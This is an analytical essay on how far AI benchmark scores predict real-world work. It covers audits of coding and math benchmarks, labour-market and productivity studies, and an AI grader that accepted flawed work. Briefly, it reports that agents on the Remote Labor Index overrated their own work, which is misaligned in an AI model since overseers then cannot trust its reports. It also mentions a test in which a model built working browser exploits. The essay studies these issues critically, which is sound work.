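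Some newer models did worse on this test than older ones. Zenil takes this as evidence that companies are optimising their models to do well on human tests. He told Nautilus that he remains sceptical that language models do higher-level reasoning, but that pure pattern matching has got further than he expected. His standard is demanding, because he defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction, which no person achieves. The newer models have also solved harder mathematical problems over the same period, so a lower score on his test evidently doesn't prevent that kind of progress.

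### ARC-AGI from launch to saturation

Scores on Chollet's original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, have risen quickly. The best program in the 2024 competition reached about 54%. Soon afterwards, a preliminary version of o3 scored 88% at its high-effort setting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In March 2025, the foundation launched ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same type of puzzle, with grids and hidden rules. The best systems scored only a few percent at the time, but Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% less than a year later. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues suggest that models have become too dependent on the usual way of writing the grids as numbers, on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Changing which number stands for red would not affect a solver who had grasped the rule about the top and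 bottom objects.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game, but the best model scored 0.5% at launch, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra and published two scores from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

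The difference comes from the harness. The first figure is from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The second is from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for context management, which controls what stays in the model's input as a task goes on. The record of a long game can exceed what the model can usefully take in at once. If a player learns on the tenth move that blue doors need a key, and the software later drops that move from the record, the player may have to learn it again on the hundredth.

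The 62.7% is therefore the figure to use when comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5 or with earlier models, and the foundation treats it that way. The 99.9% measures what the model can do together with software that its maker designed, so it is more relevant to what effects the product could have. Because the underlying model was the same, the higher score also suggests that many of Astra's losses under the Standard harness came from how the software handled the record.

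Both scores come from games the foundation does not publish, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised solutions. But the ARC-AGI-3 format had been public for almost six months, so developers could have built similar games for training. The foundation has said it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

### New mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of math problems whose answers are checked by software. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. It released a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4, so scores from before and after the correction are not strictly comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September, then solved the last problem no AI had solved. The corrections can't account for a rise that large. Still, the people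 who wrote the problems knew the answers, and OpenAI, which funded the original benchmark, had access to many of the problems.

In 2025, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students whose problems are new to all entrants. The contest's markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. Marcus noted that months earlier, models had done very badly on competition problems within hours of the problems' release, before companies could train on them. The olympiad results showed that the models could now write proofs for new problems, though decades of past examples exist for problems of this kind.

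An open problem is a stricter test, because no training data can contain a solution that nobody has found. Erdős Problem 1196 had been open for about 60 years when Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, solved it with ChatGPT. The problem concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. According to Nautilus, the model supplied the main idea and leading mathematicians verified the proof.

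The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points allow at most five such pairs, formed by two equilateral triangles that share a side. It is hard to determine how the maximum grows for very large n. An OpenAI model solved the problem in May 2026. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model reasoned without the proof assistant Lean, so mathematicians had to judge the argument by reading it. Even Kambhampati did not dispute the result and said "we are in wondrous times".

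Zenil argues that the systems behind recent proofs are no longer language models alone, since companies connect the models to software that follows formal rules. AlphaProof Nexus does use such software, but according to Bubeck, the system behind the unit distance proof does not. Quanta Magazine also reports that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. The rediscovered solutions are weaker evidence than the improvements, because the originals could have been in the training data.

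A model that solves an open problem has not simply remembered the answer, so the strict claim that these systems only repeat their training data is false. But the new proof may combine techniques that mathematicians have used many times before. Mathematicians do this too, and it can be very valuable, though combining known techniques is easier than inventing one. An outsider who sees only the finished proof can't always tell how far it was from the nearest example in the training data.

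Successes also attract more attention than failures. Google DeepMind reported how often AlphaProof Nexus failed. Without similar figures for ChatGPT and OpenAI's other models, we can't tell whether they can solve typical open problems or only a few that happen to suit them.

### Broader generalisation or broader training

One possible explanation for why models now solve new puzzles and open problems is that they have learned to generalise better. Kambhampati instead attributes this to companies adding more kinds of problem to the training data, along with clever rewards, so that fewer tests fall outside it. Scores would be expected to rise under either explanation.

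The new ConceptARC puzzles provide some evidence for each. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 10.5% on them, while the later and slightly smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored 63.5%. Neither model could have memorised the puzzles, so the newer one is much better at puzzles it has not seen. But researchers had already published several programs that generate ARC-style puzzles in bulk, and the newer model may have trained on far more of them.

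A second experiment by Mondorf and colleagues shows how much extra training examples can raise a score. They trained a network with only 18 million parameters on three examples of each puzzle, and it got 17.6% of the test grids right. When they trained a network of the same design on 24 examples of each, it got 77.4% right, more than any of the large models. Someone who didn't know about the extra examples might have mistaken the effect of more training for far better abstract reasoning.

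The researchers also examined the models' internal activity. In the later layers of Qwen3.5-27B, two puzzles that required the same action, such as moving an object, usually produced more similar patterns of activity than two that required different actions. This held in 73% of comparisons (chance would give 50%), and in 72% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. So the model seems to represent something more abstract than the appearance of the grids. Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the model uses this information to find its answers. They could test this by altering the patterns and seeing whether the answers change.

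Designers of a new benchmark look for tasks that current models fail, so the low scores at the launch of each ARC-AGI benchmark are weaker evidence for Kambhampati than they seem. The best models had nearly mastered the first version when they scored 0.5% on the third, and scores rose only after developers had been able to study the new format. One might have expected a general ability to infer rules to carry over better, but choosing tasks this way almost guarantees a low score at launch. A fairer test would fix a method of making puzzles before anyone tried them on a model, keep every puzzle that people could solve, and test each new model, on the day of its release, on a new type of puzzle.

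Even that test would not reveal what was in a closed model's training data. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to control the data themselves. They could train copies of one model on 10, 20 and 40 kinds of problem, keeping the total amount of practice the same, and test every copy on a kind that none had seen. If the copies scored 12%, 13% and 12%, training on more kinds of problem would not have helped with kinds outside the training data. Scores of 12%, 30% and 55% would mean that varied practice had taught the model something general. Both explanations would then be partly right, because broader training would have caused the broader generalisation.

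The ConceptARC generator would suit a small version of this experiment. It labels each puzzle by its action, so researchers could leave out of training every puzzle that involves, for example, colouring an object like a checkerboard. The same experiment with research problems would be much more expensive, but its result would matter more. If training helps only with the kinds of problem it covers, developers will need new data for every kind of research they want to automate.

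## What a higher benchmark score says about real work

People who treat a benchmark score as a forecast about work assume that the score reflects an ability, that the ability carries over to real tasks, and that success at separate tasks adds up to a whole job. Similar assumptions can fail for drivers. Someone who passes the theory test for a driving licence probably knows the rules of the road but may still be unable to drive across a city. Someone who can drive across a city may still make a poor courier, because couriers also have to plan a round, deal with customers and turn up every morning.

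### When a test becomes a target

In 2025 James Fodor argued, partly in reply to an article on reasoning models by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, that benchmark scores are a poor guide to what language models can do elsewhere. He objected that developers target the benchmarks, that researchers assume the tests are relevant without checking, and that a task may require insight from a person but not from a model.

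The first complaint is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If a government judges hospitals by how long patients wait after entering the emergency department, managers can improve the figures by keeping patients outside in ambulances. High benchmark scores bring AI companies publicity and customers, so the companies have reason to choose designs and training data that raise the scores, whether or not the models improve at anything else. Fodor compares this to coaching for IQ tests, which raises people's scores but makes the scores less predictive of performance on other tasks.

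A company can also raise a score without meaning to. Benchmarks often end up on the web, and developers train models on text from the web, so a model's training data can contain test questions or close variants of them, which is called contamination. In one of Fodor's examples, GPT-4 answered 65% of a set of published physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. In another, the language model BERT learned to solve logic problems almost perfectly, but when researchers picked problems of the same kind with a slightly different procedure, it did much worse, and close to chance on the harder ones.

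Google released BERT in 2018 and OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so these examples don't show what current models can do. Fodor acknowledged that reasoning models were too new for much independent testing, but expected them to have the same weakness. Those models have since solved mathematical problems whose answers nobody knew. The general argument doesn't depend on the old examples. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could turn bugs in a copy of the Firefox browser, without some of its defences, into working attacks. The model fully succeeded 72% of the time, but nearly always by using the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the figure fell to 4.4%. The 72% was accurate for that test, but it would have been a very poor estimate of the model's success rate against browsers in general.

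Fodor's point about insight resembles Chollet's warning that we can infer general ability from a person's skill but not from a program's. On the science benchmark GPQA, experts did four times as well as non-experts on the hardest questions and twice as well on the easier ones. Language models scored about the same on both, so the questions that are hard for people were apparently not especially hard for the models. Fodor similarly doubted that FrontierMath problems require deep understanding from a model just because they require it from a mathematician. The model's answers are still as useful, but we have one less reason to expect it to do other things that a person with the same score could do.

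### Whether a benchmark measures what it is named after

Fodor thinks most benchmarks lack construct validity, which is psychologists' term for how well a test measures the ability it is named after. A spelling test read aloud in a noisy hall has poor construct validity because it partly measures hearing.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 benchmarks from six leading conferences, using 29 expert reviewers. Almost every benchmark had a weakness. About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence or argument that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

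Small choices can distort what a test measures. Competitors in the AIME mathematics competition can't use calculators, so its designers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that success on these questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. They consider GSM8K, the school problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues rewrote, a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they have doubts about using the same score to measure logical reasoning.

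The review covers conference papers published up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies developed. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 articles, they agreed only moderately. The review also can't show how misleading the scores are, because an article that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a good test.

### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to build a good test even from real work. It contains 500 problems that programmers reported in open-source software and later fixed. The model receives the report and the code as it was before programmers fixed it, and has to write its own fix. The model succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests, some of which check that it has not broken anything else. According to Epoch AI, an engineer could fix most of the problems in less than an hour.

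In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution would fail if it used another name. Other tests checked for fixes to separate problems that the model had not been asked to solve.

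About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. If they were all impossible, a model could score at most 84% without inside knowledge. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the task, for at least some problems. Gemini did this for one problem when given only its ID number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a setting that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model mentioned in its chain of thought that a later version of the software had added it.

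The flaws in the tests make scores too low and contamination makes them too high, but these errors may not cancel out. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months, starting before OpenAI's recommendation.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and engineers who examined the same suspicious cases identified 249. The faults included tests that were too strict, tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, and instructions that left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour.

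If the 30% estimate is right, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests, lucky guesses or contamination could explain this. OpenAI had found contamination in SWE-bench Pro as well, though less often. Models almost certainly got better at programming in those eight months, but the 57-point rise does not measure by how much.

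### Combining many flawed tests

One reply to these criticisms is that forecasters don't need to rely on a single benchmark. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so forecasters can combine the scores. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines them into one number for each model.

The index uses a method that educational researchers developed to compare students who have taken different examinations. Each model m has an unknown capability C, and each benchmark b has an unknown difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The predicted score is

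score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Software then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores researchers have collected. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score about 27%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 about 73%. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 160 and the same slope, the model at 150 should score about 27%. Researchers can compare the capabilities of two models that have no test in common, as long as enough other models have taken both sets of tests.

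The formula contains only the difference between C and D, so adding ten points to every capability and difficulty wouldn't change any prediction. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A score of 150 doesn't mean a model is 15% more capable than one scoring 130.

Averaging scores from many benchmarks reduces independent errors. Suppose each of 40 benchmarks is off by about 10 points, some too high and some too low. Their average will typically be off by only 10/√40, or about 1.6 points. But if every benchmark overstates performance at real work by 20 points, because test questions come with clear instructions and real work often doesn't, the average will also overstate it by 20 points, no matter how many benchmarks are included.

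Because benchmark scores are correlated, someone who knows how a model did on 20 tests can predict its score on a similar test. It's less clear what the common factor is. In a school for pupils aged 5 to 16, those with bigger feet tend to have larger vocabularies and run faster, because all three increase with age. A statistician who didn't know the pupils' ages would find a strong common factor, but would be wrong to interpret it as a single ability.

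Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found something similar in a large set of public leaderboard results. The dominant factor in the scores appeared to reflect the size of the language model. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects several separate capabilities, which in turn affect the scores, allowing for measurement error. This removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis better than a rival method did.

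Size alone can't explain the newest results, since Qwen3.5-27B did six times as well as the slightly larger Qwen3-32B on the new ConceptARC puzzles. The common factor might still have a broader cause, such as how much companies spend on training or their habit of adding practice problems in every tested subject at once. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that people's scores on mental tests would rise together even if nobody had a general ability, as long as each test drew on a large, overlapping selection of separate skills.

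The index doesn't show whether models have a single ability like human intelligence. Whether they do hardly matters for forecasting results on similar tests, but it matters a good deal for forecasting performance on work that no benchmark resembles, because a general ability would carry over to that work and a collection of practised skills might not.

### Patches that pass the tests

METR compared one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, with the judgement of maintainers, the programmers who decide which proposed changes an open-source project accepts. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI. The researchers did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

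The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, so their standards had shifted or their decisions were partly a matter of taste. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34%, for example, became an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their work than when automated tests did. Without it, the gap would have been 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

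Maintainers rejected some changes because they were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, which a programmer could often fix. Other changes had more serious faults: they broke another part of the software or did not solve the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of these serious faults among its passing changes. By Claude 4.5 Sonnet, most of the improvement was in code quality.

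The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions would remove many of the faults and doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may have changed. But the study shows that a change can pass the benchmark and still not be usable by a project, so a forecaster who treats every pass as usable work will expect too much from a given score.

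### Paid work

Two newer benchmarks are based on work that people do for money. One is OpenAI's GDPval, for which experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. OpenAI says the tasks are private, which reduces the risk that a model saw them in training. In December 2025, the company reported that GPT-5.2's work was judged better than or as good as the expert's in 70.9% of comparisons.

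The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with the data company Scale AI, has 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had completed. They include architectural plans, animated advertisements, sound effects and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators compare the model's work on each project with the freelancer's. The model succeeds if a majority find that its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a "reasonable client" would accept it.

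GPT-5.2 succeeded on 2.5% of these projects. The two benchmarks define success in much the same way, but its success rate on one is almost 30 times its rate on the other. The model's settings may have differed, but the type of work probably explains more of the gap. Most GDPval tasks ask for a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A Remote Labor Index project may require a three-dimensional model of a house that looks right from every side, and in some failed projects the house changed from one view to the next. Neither figure shows how well the model does professional work in general.

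Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen reported in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking on 10 November 2026 with 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra had 20.8%. GPT-6 Astra also had nearly perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and in one test of ARC-AGI-3.

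Part of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% may come from the harness rather than the models. In the original tests, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes tests that allowed $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. These more generous limits are reasonable if the aim is to find out what the systems can do, since a client who saved hundreds of dollars might gladly pay $150.

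A perfect score is also too high a standard for human-level ability here. If a second freelancer, exactly as good as the first, repeated every project and evaluators found a tie 20% of the time, the second freelancer would do better on 40% of the projects and tie on 20%, for a score of 60%. Real evaluators may find more ties, which would raise that score. Without a second group of freelancers, nobody knows how far 41.3% is from the human level.

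But the projects leave out much of what freelancers do. Scale Labs excluded work that involves talking to clients, physical labour or results that take months to assess. A $50 logo also counts as much towards the score as a $5,000 building plan. An AI system that completes 41% of these projects can't necessarily do 41% of a freelancer's job, let alone 41% of all remote work. Models often fail at programming projects too, Welingelichte Kringen reports, even though they pass most of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

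Someone also has to tell the good results from the bad ones. For one design project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the 3D model to see the flaws. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to do such checks and adjusted it to match human decisions about earlier AI models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.25%. So people rejected at least 65% of the projects that the judge accepted.

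The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help researchers see which of two systems is better. GDPval's automated grader matches human judgments more closely. It agrees with experts only about five percentage points less often than experts agree with each other, although OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

### How errors add up over a long task

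A job also takes more steps than most tests, so small errors have more chances to compound. If one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, a model that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

People make mistakes at every stage of a long project too, and finish because they notice many of them. Suppose that a model makes an error on a fraction e of its steps, detects a fraction d of those errors straight away, and repeats the step until it finds nothing wrong. If it never rejects a correct step, the share of steps that end up wrong is

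e(1 − d) / (1 − ed).

The table shows what happens when the model detects nine errors out of ten.

| Errors per step | Number of steps | Success with no correction | Success when the model detects 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 46% | 92% |
| 5% | 100 | 0.6% | 59% |
| 1% | 15 | 86% | 98% |
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 90% |

Over 100 steps, a model that often makes mistakes but checks its work well succeeds more often (59%) than one that rarely makes mistakes but never checks (37%). A benchmark of short questions would rank the second model higher, because such benchmarks mostly measure how often the first attempt is right.

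The share of its errors that a model detects depends on the work. A coding agent can run its code and read the error messages. An agent that has misunderstood what the client wants may check its work against the same misunderstanding and find nothing wrong. If the model with a 1% error rate detected only half its errors, its chance of completing 100 steps would be 60% instead of 90%.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents tended to overrate their own work, so it added a second agent to examine each result as a demanding client would and send it back for revision. This improved the results, though the center doesn't say by how much. Its experience with the AI judge suggests that such a critic will still miss many faults, particularly in work that requires skill with professional software.

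On the Remote Labor Index, the center found that the success rate stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. If an hour of human work were a fixed number of steps, a model that completed half of all four-hour projects would complete only a quarter of the eight-hour ones and about 3% of the 20-hour ones. The numbers were small, since even Fable 5 succeeded on only about 38 projects, but the result makes sense given how unevenly the models perform. In minutes they can finish some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

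Detecting mistakes early matters most when an agent's actions affect other people. An agent can correct a wrong price in a draft invoice, but if it detects the mistake only after sending the invoice to 400 customers, someone has to write to all of them, and some may already have paid.

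## Effects measured outside tests

People already use AI systems for paid work, so researchers can measure some effects directly instead of predicting them from benchmark scores. Proof that the models only imitate reasoning wouldn't undo those effects, though it could change forecasts of future ones.

It is often hard to show that AI caused an effect. For example, a firm that buys AI tools may also have hired better staff that year. A trial that assigns AI use at random avoids this problem, but most of the data come from people and companies that chose whether to use AI.

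### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it.

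METR began a second trial that August, with newer tools and 57 programmers. Tasks now took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had taken part before, and 4% less for the 47 new participants. The confidence intervals for both figures run from a clear reduction in time to a 9% increase (METR, 2026), so chance could account for either result.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for this reason. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. Suppose a programmer has two tasks like that, and eight five-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If the programmer submits only the five-hour tasks, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks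 the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but can't say by how much.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

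AI may not have caused all of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate was that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, which used only developers who had not yet started using AI for comparison, put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a gain that grows with use. AI probably raised output at this company, but how much is uncertain.

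The company had also turned its measure into a target, but developers apparently didn't split their work into smaller pieces to reach it, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, the company was an unusually favourable place for AI because it didn't limit how much its engineers could spend on the tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on one of them rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

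AI use raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. Critics of AI reasoning might expect this difference if the newer code more closely resembles the models' training data. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and He and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. A manager of a 20-year-old banking system would want to know which explanation is right before expecting the same gain.

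### From code to finished software

A pull request is only a step towards software that someone uses. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

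| Measure of work | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. The likely reason is that someone still has to review the changes, fit them together and decide when the program is ready for the public, and this work didn't speed up as much as writing code did.

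Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. An elasticity of zero would mean that it can't make up for any of it. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for the code that AI helps produce and the human work that follows. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

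where A is the amount of code and H is the amount of human work on it, each set to 1 before AI arrives. The power of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises to only about 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it to no more than 1.26. But if people could also do twice as much reviewing and testing, Y would be about 2.27.

The company that He and colleagues studied ran into this bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied on software to do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

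Despite this, developers did not have to reverse a larger share of the changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This measure would not capture a fault that takes two years to appear. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, gives less reassuring figures from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work. Among 22,000 developers, bugs and review time grew several times faster than individual output.

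The question of whether AI reasons starts to matter when a company wants to remove human review entirely. An AI reviewer that works well on familiar code might approve a serious mistake in an unusual part of the program, particularly if it was trained on the same kind of data as the AI that wrote the code.

More releases also don't guarantee more users. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared in four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data leave out software that companies build for their own staff, which may be useful without ever appearing in a marketplace.

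### Profits and company statements

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June for the consultancy McKinsey. Among respondents in organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were using AI agents beyond the trial stage, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of all respondents who attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI stayed at 37%. About 6% attributed at least 5% of that profit to AI and called the effect significant, a share that also barely changed.

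The survey counts organisations, so it would miss some growth in profit. A company that gained $1 million from AI last year and $50 million this year would be in the 37% both times. Competition may also pass the gains to customers. If every firm that designs websites can do the work in half the time, prices may fall and profits may stay the same.

Eighty percent of the respondents said that AI had made them more productive, but this is their opinion rather than a measurement. The programmers in METR's first trial expected AI to save them time, but they took longer with it. Respondents may also be poor at forecasting job cuts. In the 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year, but only about half as many now report that it did.

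Executives often give much larger figures. According to *Vibe Coding*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it. The payments company Stripe reports that its agents produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week with no human-written code. Even if accurate, these figures measure how much code AI writes rather than how much more the companies produce. At the company with the doubling target, AI was responsible for about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, but the main estimate of the gain from AI was 46%.

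### Young workers

If companies can get more work from the same staff, they may hire fewer people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for signs of this in records from the payroll company ADP, which covered between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect.

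From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

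Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these patterns without claiming that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their sample, which overrepresents large firms. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT was released.

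Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose remote work as a rival explanation. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners who work from home, so they may prefer experienced staff. Researchers have trouble separating the two explanations because AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home, such as software development and management consulting. Rankings of occupations by exposure to AI and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the rankings match exactly.

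To separate the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring, researchers need jobs that suit one but not the other. If junior hiring fell in jobs that suit remote work but not AI, and held up in jobs that suit AI but not remote work, remote work would be the better explanation. Lambert and Schindler made a comparison of this kind using records of 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries. When they estimated each effect separately, high exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they estimated both together, the remote work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often to a level they couldn't distinguish from zero.

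The timing also fits remote work as an explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the junior share of hires started to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than others, but he found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI (Temple University, 2026).

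Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after accounting for remote work. The two studies measure different things, one the number of young people employed and the other the balance between junior and senior hires, and the payroll data run to a later date. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they note that the gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, which is hard to explain by interest rate rises that had ended long before. The effects of remote work and AI may also overlap. Forked Lightning argues that remote work broke junior jobs into digital tasks that a machine could take over. If that is right, adjusting for remote work would also remove some of the effect of AI.

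Data from other countries are also mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) summarises a report by Germany's ifo Institute, which found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by 14% since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. The report also found that total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8%. Eurofound, an EU agency, studied all 27 member countries and found no disproportionate effect on the young. In 2025, 30.3% of recently hired young people went into occupations with high AI use, up from 27.7% in 2019.

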